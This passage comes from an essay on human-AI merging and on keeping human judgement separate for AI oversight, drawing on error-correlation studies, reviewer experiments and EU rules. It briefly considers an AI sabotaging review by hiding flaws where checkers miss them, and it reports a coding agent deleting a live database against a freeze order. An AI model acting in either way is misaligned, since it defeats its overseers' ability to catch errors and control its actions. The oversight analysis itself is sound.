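Control matters most for agency, and a deeper merger may require less of it. Zohny and Savulescu worry that one person could be "locked out" while the other's mind decides what the pair does and says. They imagine a woman, Sarah, whose partner stimulates her brain whenever she starts to question their relationship. She feels more attached to him and mistakes the feeling for her own. Such abuse might be easier to prove than ordinary manipulation, though, if the law required interfaces to show users exactly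 how someone was using the device.

Sarah could write an advance directive that ends the connection if it changes her core values. But the changed Sarah may not want to leave. Zohny and Savulescu give a similar example of a patient whose brain implant makes her more impulsive. She likes her new personality and refuses an adjustment that might restore the old one. Zohny and Savulescu think advance directives are poorly suited to these cases. They limit their discussion to two consenting humans, but the risk of domination would probably be more one-sided with an AI, since it could have far more information about the person than she had about it.

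*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2021), by John Danaher and Steve Petersen, is much more hopeful. It argues that humans could plausibly join into a single mind and that this might be a form of flourishing. Danaher and Petersen think people who recoil from the idea are judging it by values they happen to hold as individuals, and should be more open to other kinds of value. The Nation, by contrast, presents a hive mind as a serious drawback of uploading, because people who could share memories with a click would lose the boundaries between them.

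Danaher and Petersen challenge only the last step of the argument against merging, that individual agency must be worth more than what replaces it. Openness to new values is a good reason not to dismiss the idea of a hivemind, but a weak reason to join one, especially if nobody can leave afterwards. Their case also applies better to a union of humans than to a merger in which a company's AI does most of the thinking.

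Schneider's *From LLMs to the Global Brain* describes a hive that people could become part of without choosing to. She argues that AI services are joining into planet-wide networks, and that people become nodes in these networks by exchanging information with them through phones, wearables or implants. If no such "global brain" exists yet, she expects one within five to ten years. She thinks its users could lose some freedom of action, like cells in a body.

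Her definition of a node is very broad, though, since it covers anyone who gives and receives feedback. By that standard a shopper is a node in the economy, yet shoppers still decide what to cook. She also argues that users may not know which systems they belong to or where those systems end. This is more worrying, because the nurse can stop using an assistant she distrusts but can't choose to leave a network she doesn't know she is in.

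### What people with implants report

Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who took part in the first human trial of an implant that predicted seizures. The device recorded brain activity and warned them with a coloured light when a seizure was likely, but it did not act on the brain. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019) reports that the device gave some patients a stronger sense of self and of control, but left others distressed and feeling that they had lost control.

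Rita Leggett, an Australian participant, was one of those who gained. She could take medication when the light warned her, and she came to feel that she and the device had become one. Gilbert and two co-authors published her story in 2023 as *How I Became Myself After Merging With a Computer*. When the company that made the implant ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she and her husband tried to buy it. Her experience supports Clark and Chalmers's view, at least as a description of how an aid can feel to its user. It also shows how much power a provider has over someone whose mind includes its product.

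Six volunteers are too few to show how common either reaction is. Reports about deep brain stimulation, which sends current into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, also vary. In a French study published in 2006, some patients said they felt like a robot or an electric doll. Gilbert and other colleagues later reviewed the literature and found little first-hand evidence for the common claim that stimulation changes people's personalities.

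Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, wanted to merge. He told Vance that before the operation he felt he only took in resources and gave "nothing out", and he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. In a Neuralink update from spring 2024, he said the implant let him do things on his own again without needing his family at all hours. Neuralink would naturally choose favourable quotations, but independent interviews with him give much the same picture.

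Arbaugh lost some of that control within weeks of the surgery, when many of the implant's threads pulled back from his brain and the cursor became harder to move. Neuralink's engineers rewrote the software that interpreted the remaining signals, and his control returned. He could notice both changes by watching whether the cursor went where he meant it to go. He couldn't use the same check to tell if an implant had changed what he wanted, because the cursor would still go where he meant it to.

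## Whether separate human judgement makes AI safer

If an implant changed what Noland Arbaugh wanted, a friend who remembered what he used to want might be the first to notice. Critics of merging humans with AI hope that human judgement can protect people from AI errors in a similar way, by staying separate from the system it checks. "Separate" can mean separate bodies and hardware, separately formed judgements, or separate authority to decide and to stop, and these protect against different dangers.

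### What "separate" can mean

A person and an AI have separate hardware if a fault in the AI can't reach the person's brain and the person still functions when the AI is turned off. This separation supports the claim that people could recover from an AI's failure, and it also matters in an attack. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers companies that use one family of AI models to write software, defend it and test it. An attacker who corrupts those models also corrupts every check that runs on them, so the power to halt them has to come from outside. But separate hardware doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem, because a person such as an insurance clerk can have it and still sign whatever the AI approves.

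A person's judgement is separate from an AI's if they form it without first adopting the AI's view. This separation supports the claim that people will catch some of the AI's errors. It doesn't require the person to be physically separate from the machine, since someone with an implant that only moves a cursor can disagree with an AI as easily as anyone else.

A person has separate authority over an AI if they can decide what it is for, refuse what it proposes and stop it, all without its agreement. Such authority supports the claim that people will stay in charge and that somebody will answer for the results. A clerk can have separate judgement without authority if every objection goes to a manager who always sides with the AI. A director who can shut the AI down has authority, but she isn't exercising separate judgement if she asks the AI whether to do it.

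Human authority may also have little effect without some physical separation to enforce it. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had ordered a freeze on changes. The data was restored from a stored snapshot. In response, the vendor made the system automatically separate development data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

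### How many errors get past both

The value of separately formed judgements can be worked out. Suppose an AI handles a stream of cases and a person checks each one. Let b(x) be the chance that the AI errs on case x, and t(x) the chance that the person misses the error if there is one. If nothing else links the two on a given case, an error gets past both with probability b(x)·t(x). Averaging over all cases gives the share in which an error escapes:

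escaped errors = E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E stands for the average over cases. The first term on the right is the product of the two overall rates. The second, the covariance, is positive if the person tends to miss errors on the same cases where the AI tends to make them, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if the person is best at catching errors on the cases where the AI is most likely to make them.

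Suppose, using made-up numbers, that nine in ten insurance claims are simple and one is complicated, and that two clerks, Ruth and Omar, could each check the AI's work.

| | Plain claims | Tangled claims | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI errs | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Chance that Ruth misses an error | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Chance that Omar misses an error | 16% | 6% | 15% |

In every 10,000 claims, 75 of the AI's errors would get past Ruth, who struggles with the same tangled claims as the AI, but only 21 would get past Omar. The two clerks have the same average miss rate, so an employer who compared only those rates would think them equally good. Multiplying that rate by the AI's average error rate would give an estimate of 30 missed errors for each clerk.

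Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI which spots only 70 per cent of laboratory hazards can still make a laboratory safer, because it doesn't get tired or distracted. If a researcher spots 80 per cent, Radpour calculates that only 6 per cent of hazards will be missed by both, which is 20 per cent of 30 per cent. This assumes that the AI's errors and the researcher's are uncorrelated. Depending on the correlation, the figure could be anything from zero to 20 per cent, and at 20 per cent the AI would find nothing that the researcher had missed. Radpour does say that the benefit depends on uncorrelated errors, and that the most dangerous situation is one in which people defer to wrong outputs, but the calculation assumes that they don't defer.

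The idea comes from software engineering. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs more reliable by getting several teams to write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when this would help. They imagined a large population of programmers and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random would both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs:

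both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance here is the covariance of θ with itself, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely. Separately written programs, even by programmers who have never met, therefore fail independently only in that case.

A person and an AI may find different things hard, so the covariance of their mistakes can be lower than this, and even negative, as in Omar's case. But if the person reads the AI's answer first, right answers help her and wrong ones mislead her, so more of her mistakes fall on the cases the AI gets wrong. This raises the covariance, though her overall accuracy may hardly change.

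In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in sentences written by an AI. They split the people into ten groups, most of which got a different kind of help from an AI fact-checker, and warned everyone that its verdicts could be wrong. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did better than unaided people when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

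### People and AI on 3,957 safety questions

The most extensive evidence on this comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Most of the questions were close to the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task.

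The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 65.3 per cent of the questions correctly. Three people working without AI help got 62.5 per cent right when their most common answer was taken as the committee's. The committees were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, and the reverse was true of 15.5 per cent. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had given it would have scored 78.0 per cent.

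The person and the AI were both wrong on the remaining 22 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13 per cent (37.5 per cent of 34.7 per cent), so the covariance was about nine percentage points. Some of that may come from errors in the answer key, which Shi and colleagues required to be at least 90 per cent accurate. Where the key is wrong, a person and an AI who are both right are both marked wrong. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that AI found hard, so the gap between 65.3 and 78.0 per cent is probably larger than it would be in everyday work.

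Other people answered the same questions with help. In one version, they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and with no sign of which it favoured. Their overall accuracy was 61.7 per cent, nearly the same as without help. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for the committees without help.

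This would let considerably more errors escape. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 per cent of all questions. Unaided committees were also wrong on 63.3 per cent of those questions, so both were wrong on 22 per cent of the total. Committees with help were wrong on 79.4 per cent of the questions Sonnet missed, which raises the share where both were wrong to about 27.5 per cent. Even someone who always chose correctly between the two answers could then score only about 72.5 per cent.

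In another version, Gemini 3 Flash divided each question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. With this help, people's overall accuracy was two percentage points higher, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong was 21.8 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent without help. A company that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy would have considered the help a success.

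One question concerned a chatbot whose answer to a user about eating disorders had assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. The answer key counts this as deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet suggested both answers but gave a more persuasive reason for "not deceptive", and two of the three people who saw its suggestions chose that. This was fairly typical. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from its list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

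The comparison between helped and unhelped people is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies with different participants, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The people who received help may therefore have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Still, the pattern agrees with the fact-checking experiments and the earlier evidence that people often follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

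### Choosing whom to believe

Nobody has a perfect chooser, so the practical substitute is software that sends each question to either a person or the AI, usually according to how confident each is. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, with several rules for choosing between the two. Even when they took whichever rule did best on the test questions, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the person and the AI was better overall. Pairing Sonnet with unaided people worked better than most combinations, but it gained only about one point over all the test questions, while a perfect chooser would have gained twelve.

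Software of this kind fails when the AI is consistently wrong. In 39 cases, Sonnet approved an unsafe robot task five times out of five, so the software kept Sonnet's answer even though the people had correctly refused. Such failures were concentrated in the tasks that matter most for safety. On the datasets about deception and unsafe actions, three of the methods missed the same 59 per cent or so of the corrections that people could have supplied, compared with 3 or 4 per cent on the other datasets.

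Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had already found much the same on different tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, but choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent.

The fact-checking study is more encouraging. The AI alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Sending its least confident cases to groups of people raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent, or to 91.3 per cent when the people could also see evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the cases it was unsure about, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the people.

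Separate human judgement can already improve results when an AI can detect that a task is beyond its abilities. People also often have the right answer when an AI gives a wrong one with high confidence, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell when to use the human answer.

### The cost in accuracy

Keeping a person's judgement separate from the AI's can make the person's own answers worse. In the medical trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about three points higher than those who gave their own first. A patient who has only one doctor to ask, and wants the right diagnosis, would want that doctor to look at the AI's answer.

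One reply is that a third judge can decide the cases on which the clerk and the AI disagree. In the October study, exactly one of the two was right on 28.2 per cent of the questions. The AI was right on slightly more than half of these, so a third judge would have to choose correctly more than about 55 per cent of the time to do better than the AI alone. Most of the software that Shi and colleagues tried did only slightly better than that. Reviewing more than a quarter of all cases would also be expensive, though perhaps worth it in a laboratory, where Radpour considers a false alarm a nuisance but a missed hazard a possible catastrophe.

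### People share blind spots too

Human reviewers may be less independent than the argument for separate judgement requires. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write the same anti-missile program without discussing it, then ran every program on a million random tests. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures had occurred independently at the same rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

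The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four students, for example, had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they could easily pick up such misconceptions.

Ghanem replies that the important question is whether a particular reviewer errs on the same cases as a particular AI, not whether people are independent of each other. An employer can measure this by dividing the share of errors that actually escape by the share expected from the separate error rates. A result of 1 means the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. In the invented example, Ruth's figure is 2.5 and Omar's is 0.7.

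The October study reports real measurements of a similar kind. The correlation between the human committees' errors and the AI models' errors was 0.41, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect match. Between Sonnet and Gemini it was 0.60. People do seem to make somewhat different errors from the models, but they are far from independent. The difference may also shrink, because Ghanem expects reviewers to become less independent as they see more of the AI's work. A clerk who showed independent judgement in her first week might have learned to think like the AI by the end of the year.

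### Cheaper checkers

If a checker only needs different blind spots, it doesn't have to be human. Another AI model costs less and works faster than a person. In a 2025 contest that Ghanem describes, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted in software, as well as 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. This cost about $152 a task.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Combining the programs still helped a great deal, which suggests that checkers can be very useful without being independent. On average, a single program failed 387 times, while a group of three deciding by majority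 vote failed 131 times. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

But this method may become less effective as AI improves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, also made more similar errors. Both studies predate the current models, so the trend may have changed.

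In the October study, people were better partners for an AI than another AI was. Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9 per cent on the test questions, while doing the same with people and either model would have scored at least 78.1 per cent. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

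Formal proofs are a more radical alternative. A computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification, the written description of what it should do, and the checker doesn't share the tendencies of the AI that wrote the program. Ghanem prefers such methods to AI reviewers wherever they are available. These methods can only check what someone has written down, though. A proof might show that an insurer's software pays exactly what its rules require, but not that the rules are fair or cover a kind of accident nobody thought of. Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures their AI-written programs shared to ambiguous or especially hard parts of the specification.

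The objection therefore holds for a large class of errors. Where people can specify precisely what counts as an error, a mixture of proofs, ordinary testing software and different AI models will often be a better check than a tired human. People would still have to check whether the specification itself is right.

### When AI outgrows its checkers

As an AI improves, the people checking it have fewer errors to find. Suppose a better model got only 1 per cent of the October study's questions wrong, while the people were as accurate as before and still caught 36.7 per cent of its errors. The people would be right and the AI wrong on about 0.4 per cent of the questions, while the AI would be right and the people wrong on about 37 per cent. When exactly one of them was right, it would be the people only about one time in a hundred, so a manager who looked into every disagreement would soon stop.

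Even this may be optimistic, since a better AI would probably eliminate the obvious errors first and leave the ones people also miss. Shi and colleagues don't claim to know what would happen with AI far more capable than humans. They think people may need evidence, tests or smaller questions to assess answers they couldn't have produced themselves.

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain useful for longer than comparisons of average accuracy suggest. An AI that is better overall can still be unexpectedly bad at particular problems, and people may be harder to fool with tricks designed to exploit an AI's weaknesses. AI systems might also learn to sabotage the checking process, and people have much more experience guarding against dishonest humans than dishonest AI.

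The possibility of sabotage is a good reason not to leave all the checking to AI, but human checkers can miss sabotage too. An AI that was trying to get something past a reviewer would put it where she was least likely to look. In the formula, b would be high exactly where t is high, so the covariance would be as large as the AI could make it. Its excellent record on ordinary cases would not show whether it could be trusted on the others. Reading such an AI's answers is weak protection, and separate hardware and a means of stopping the AI that it can't reach would protect better.

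### Authority without accuracy

If people become worse than AI at nearly every judgement, they might still be entitled to decide what it should do. Ghanem argues that a system's requirements belong to whoever the system is for. This doesn't assume that people are always right. An AI might know much better than a town's residents which bridge design will last, but it is up to them whether to spend the money on a bridge or a school.

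Similarly, Jain and colleagues argue that people are right by definition about their own preferences. This is a little too strong, since people often misjudge what they will enjoy. A nurse may think she wants a job without night shifts, then take one and miss the ward. But however well an AI can predict what she will enjoy, she still has the right to decide what to do with her life, just as the driver has the right to choose the destination.

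Under Ghanem's proposal, people would keep the authority to decide what a system is for, answer for what it does and be able to halt it. They would not have to approve individual actions. An AI could make thousands of decisions a second within limits a person had set beforehand, as long as someone could quickly undo those decisions. The proposal is therefore compatible with quite poor human accuracy.

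Humans still need some separate judgement, because goals and facts are hard to keep apart. A town's residents can't sensibly choose between a bridge and a school without some idea of what each would do for the town. If their only forecasts come from the AI, it can steer their choice without overruling them. They need another source of information about the consequences they care about, though they don't need to check the AI's engineering.

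Letting people stop an AI also has risks, since a person with poor judgement will sometimes stop it at the wrong moment. Someone who halts a hospital's dosing system because of a false alarm could harm the patients who depend on it. The authority to stop an AI is easiest to defend where a pause does little harm and the damage from carrying on would be permanent. Where a pause is itself dangerous, the person also needs a safe way to keep the work going without the AI.

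The argument about accountability is weaker because it rests largely on current law, such as the European Union's AI Act, and Ghanem accepts that a country could in principle write its laws differently. If a legislature allowed companies to insure against an AI's mistakes without naming anyone responsible, victims would still receive compensation, but they would have no person to question, and nobody would have had to think beforehand about how to justify the decision.

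### The case that merging is safer

Some advocates of merging accept much of this but still conclude that people should merge with AI. They argue that if human checks become less informative as AI improves, keeping people separate protects them only for a while. After that, the conflict Altman fears would begin with humans as the weaker side. People who had merged might at least keep up with AI, as Musk hopes, and be able to object before it acted.

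Merging with AI would remove the conditions people need to object to it. A person who reads an AI's answer before forming her own view is already less able to catch its mistakes. If she were connected to it all day, she might never have a chance to form a view without it, and she would increasingly make the same errors it does.

Merging a person with an AI would not necessarily give them the same interests. An AI that could copy itself, or keep running after its user died, would have much less at stake in the merger than the user would. Like a faster link between them, a merger would be fairly safe only if the AI already shared its user's goals, and in that case it would have posed little danger as a separate system.

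People can also choose some kinds of merging without the others. Arbaugh's implant connects him physically to a computer, but he can still form his own opinions and refuse what a program suggests. A general rule against implants would have deprived him of a great deal and would not have changed the clerk's situation. For safety, it makes more sense to protect separate judgement and authority, and to be strict about hardware mainly when it can write to the brain or nobody can switch it off.

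There is also a reason to delay the deeper kinds of merger while nobody can reliably verify an advanced AI's goals. People who merge may lose the skills, or the wish, to separate again, so waiting keeps both options open. Supporters of merging can fairly answer that people who wait could well lose all their influence to those who don't. But merging wouldn't give them much influence either if the AI made nearly all of the joint decisions.

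## Ways to keep human judgement separate, and their costs

Hospitals, airlines and airports had to keep people alert while they worked with reliable machines long before chatbots existed, and some of their methods could work for AI. Nearly all of these methods make the work slower or less pleasant. Researchers have tested several of the methods only in single sessions, which can't show whether people stay independent or keep their skills for months.

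### Answering before the AI does

A hospital can hide the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded her own, which should lower the covariance between her errors and the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve a similar purpose.

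Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known early test. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

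When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion chose that ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people using the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent with the forcing designs. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

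Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same, at 56 per cent without forcing and 57 per cent with it. Forcing therefore seems to have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points (calculated by subtraction). On those figures, forcing would raise total accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. The insurance clerk's AI is wrong in one case out of 200, but forcing might still be worthwhile there if a missed error did far more harm than an unnecessary objection.

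Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction could easily choose the wrong design. Forcing also helped people more if they enjoyed thinking hard, so it may help least the people who are most inclined to defer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who did not enjoy thinking hard.

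In the medical trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored slightly lower overall than those who saw it first, though the difference could be due to chance. But they scored almost nine points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The AI's answers also became less independent, because clinicians pasted their own answers in with the case. In a sample of cases, the AI's list then included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. A hospital can avoid this by giving the AI only the case.

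People may also be reluctant to change an answer once they have recorded it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants answered first and could then switch to the answer of an AI they knew to be 85 per cent accurate. Participants whom the experiment made more concerned about their image switched less often and did worse. When they kept their own answer instead of the AI's, it was right only about a quarter of the time.

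Others give up a correct answer too easily. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers before and after they saw a language model's. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They resisted wrong advice 92 per cent of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of the time when it had one.

### Written reasons

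Employers can also let people see the AI's suggestion but make them write down why they accept or reject it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with 129 students in a university class. GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for improving a research proposal. The researchers had deliberately made four of them bad, for instance by including invented references.

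Students who only had to choose accepted 65 per cent of the bad suggestions, while those who also had to give reasons accepted 41 per cent. They also accepted slightly more of the good suggestions, so having to give reasons made them more selective without making them generally more suspicious. This is a better result than Buçinca and colleagues got, but many of the written reasons were superficial, and an employee who had to write fifty a day might soon type the same phrase each time.

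One way to limit the burden is to ask for reasons only when a mistake would be serious. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) suggest automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones and using an independent check for high-risk ones. This approach depends on sorting actions correctly by risk, and they have not tested it.

### Assistants that ask questions

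An AI can also help people reach an answer without recommending one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an assistant that let people looking for themes in a text explore the evidence and its uncertainty for themselves. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments suggest that this can work, since people did better when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict.

But withholding the answer isn't always best. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw a complete one. A complete solution may give people more to check.

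Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor did no detectable harm to students' exam results, which is encouraging for teaching. However, students took each exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial can't show what they remembered months later. It also didn't test what happens when students can turn to another chatbot that simply gives the answer. A trainee doctor at the end of a long shift may well prefer that chatbot, and *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns against trainees using language models as "answer engines".

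### Second readers in breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and discuss the cases they disagree on. AI can replace one of them and read separately, or it can assist the radiologists while they read.

ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm, tested AI as a separate reader of mammograms. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers between them, while two radiologists found 250. In MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, the AI assisted the radiologists instead. It sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The radiologists could see its risk scores and marks. This approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary double reading, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers appearing between screenings.

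The assisted radiologists made the larger gain, which is some evidence against separate reading. It doesn't settle the question, because the studies used AI under different rules and neither directly compared separate reading with assisted reading.

In PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, the software prompted radiologists to look again at mammograms they had judged normal but the AI had rated highly suspicious. This "safety net" led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists' judgements weren't fully independent of the AI, though, because the software also labelled many mammograms as normal before the radiologists read them.

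Separate reading also prevents people from giving the AI's advice the wrong weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a study of 227 radiologists who, on average, gained nothing from AI help with chest X-rays because they gave it too little weight. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. That would save time, but nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes.

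The three breast-screening studies each ran for more than a year, so their gains in detection weren't limited to the first days of use. But they didn't measure how well the radiologists could still read scans without AI.

### Planted errors

People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airport baggage screeners look for even rarer targets, since most will never see a real bomb.

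Airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener sees the weapon, she presses a button and learns that it was artificial. If she misses it, the software alerts her and records the miss. The screener finds something more often, and her employer learns how often she misses things without waiting for a real attack.

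The insurance clerk's employer could do the same. At present, the clerk finds only one error every twelve and a half hours, even when she checks carefully. If the employer planted eight more errors in every 200 claims, she would find one about every 83 minutes. The software would have to remove each planted error before the firm paid the claim, because any it missed would become real mistakes.

Planted errors can also make people too suspicious. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback made people miss fewer rare targets but raise more false alarms. Employers can also only plant errors they have thought of, so a clerk who gets good at spotting altered dates may still miss an unfamiliar kind of AI mistake, or one that an AI has deliberately hidden.

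Airports have used planted images for more than twenty years, so the method is clearly practical. Its effect on screeners' long-term performance is harder to isolate because they also receive regular training and testing.

### Practice without the machine

In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable, and the European regulator issued similar guidance. Neither set a number of hours. Since 2019, a separate American rule has required airlines to train pilots in a simulator for two problems the crew of Air France 447 faced. Pilots must practise flying manually with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall.

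Manual flying alone may not preserve the skills that matter most. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to control the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing instrument failures. In a later study of 126 pilots by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, recent practice predicted manual flying performance better than total experience did. This supports regular practice, although the researchers did not assign pilots to different amounts of it.

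Hospitals are beginning to consider similar measures. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health says that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI isn't there, and asks which skills clinicians need to retain. Cognitive World's commentary *Deskilling Healthcare* (2025) proposes regular training in making decisions without AI. HFMA recommends back-up plans for working without AI, comparing them to the emergency generators in every American hospital. But a doctor's skill, unlike a generator, may fade if it goes unused between tests.

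Nabil Chehade, a surgeon also quoted by Tanner, is less worried. He once feared that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Better AI could also make some skills unnecessary, but a hospital can't know in advance which ones.

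The closest thing to long-term evidence for unaided practice comes from the Japanese colonoscopy centre, whose doctors used AI only part of the time and kept up their unaided detection for three years. But the study had no comparison group that always used AI, so the practice may not have been the reason, and the Polish doctors had some unaided practice too. The tests of forcing and written reasons were much shorter. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, Everett and colleagues' sessions took an hour, and Tao and colleagues' exercise took a single class. People judged more independently in some of these tests, but none was long enough to show that the habit lasts.

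### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require some of this separation. The AI Act's human oversight rules, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must supply such a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

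Most of this protects people's authority over the system. The part about automation bias concerns their judgement, but it requires only awareness, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias. Article 14 does not require people to form a view before they see the AI's. Its closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but both still start from the machine's match. The law also allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

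None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices among those products, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance among the high-risk uses. The insurance category doesn't obviously cover a clerk who checks claims.

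The rules do not apply to systems already in use before these dates unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who warned that such an exemption gives companies a reason to sell their riskiest systems early.

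The law does little to ensure that overseers stay competent. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no test of unaided skill or minimum amount of practice. A radiologist could meet the competence requirement when her hospital installs the AI and fall below it five years later. A 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

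A legally required overseer could even give false reassurance. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a method for banks to decide which jobs to automate. The method raises a warning when AI does at least 80 per cent of the work in a process, measured by time, but cancels it if a regulator requires a human at any point, even if that human is a clerk who no longer opens the files.

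### How many cases to read without AI

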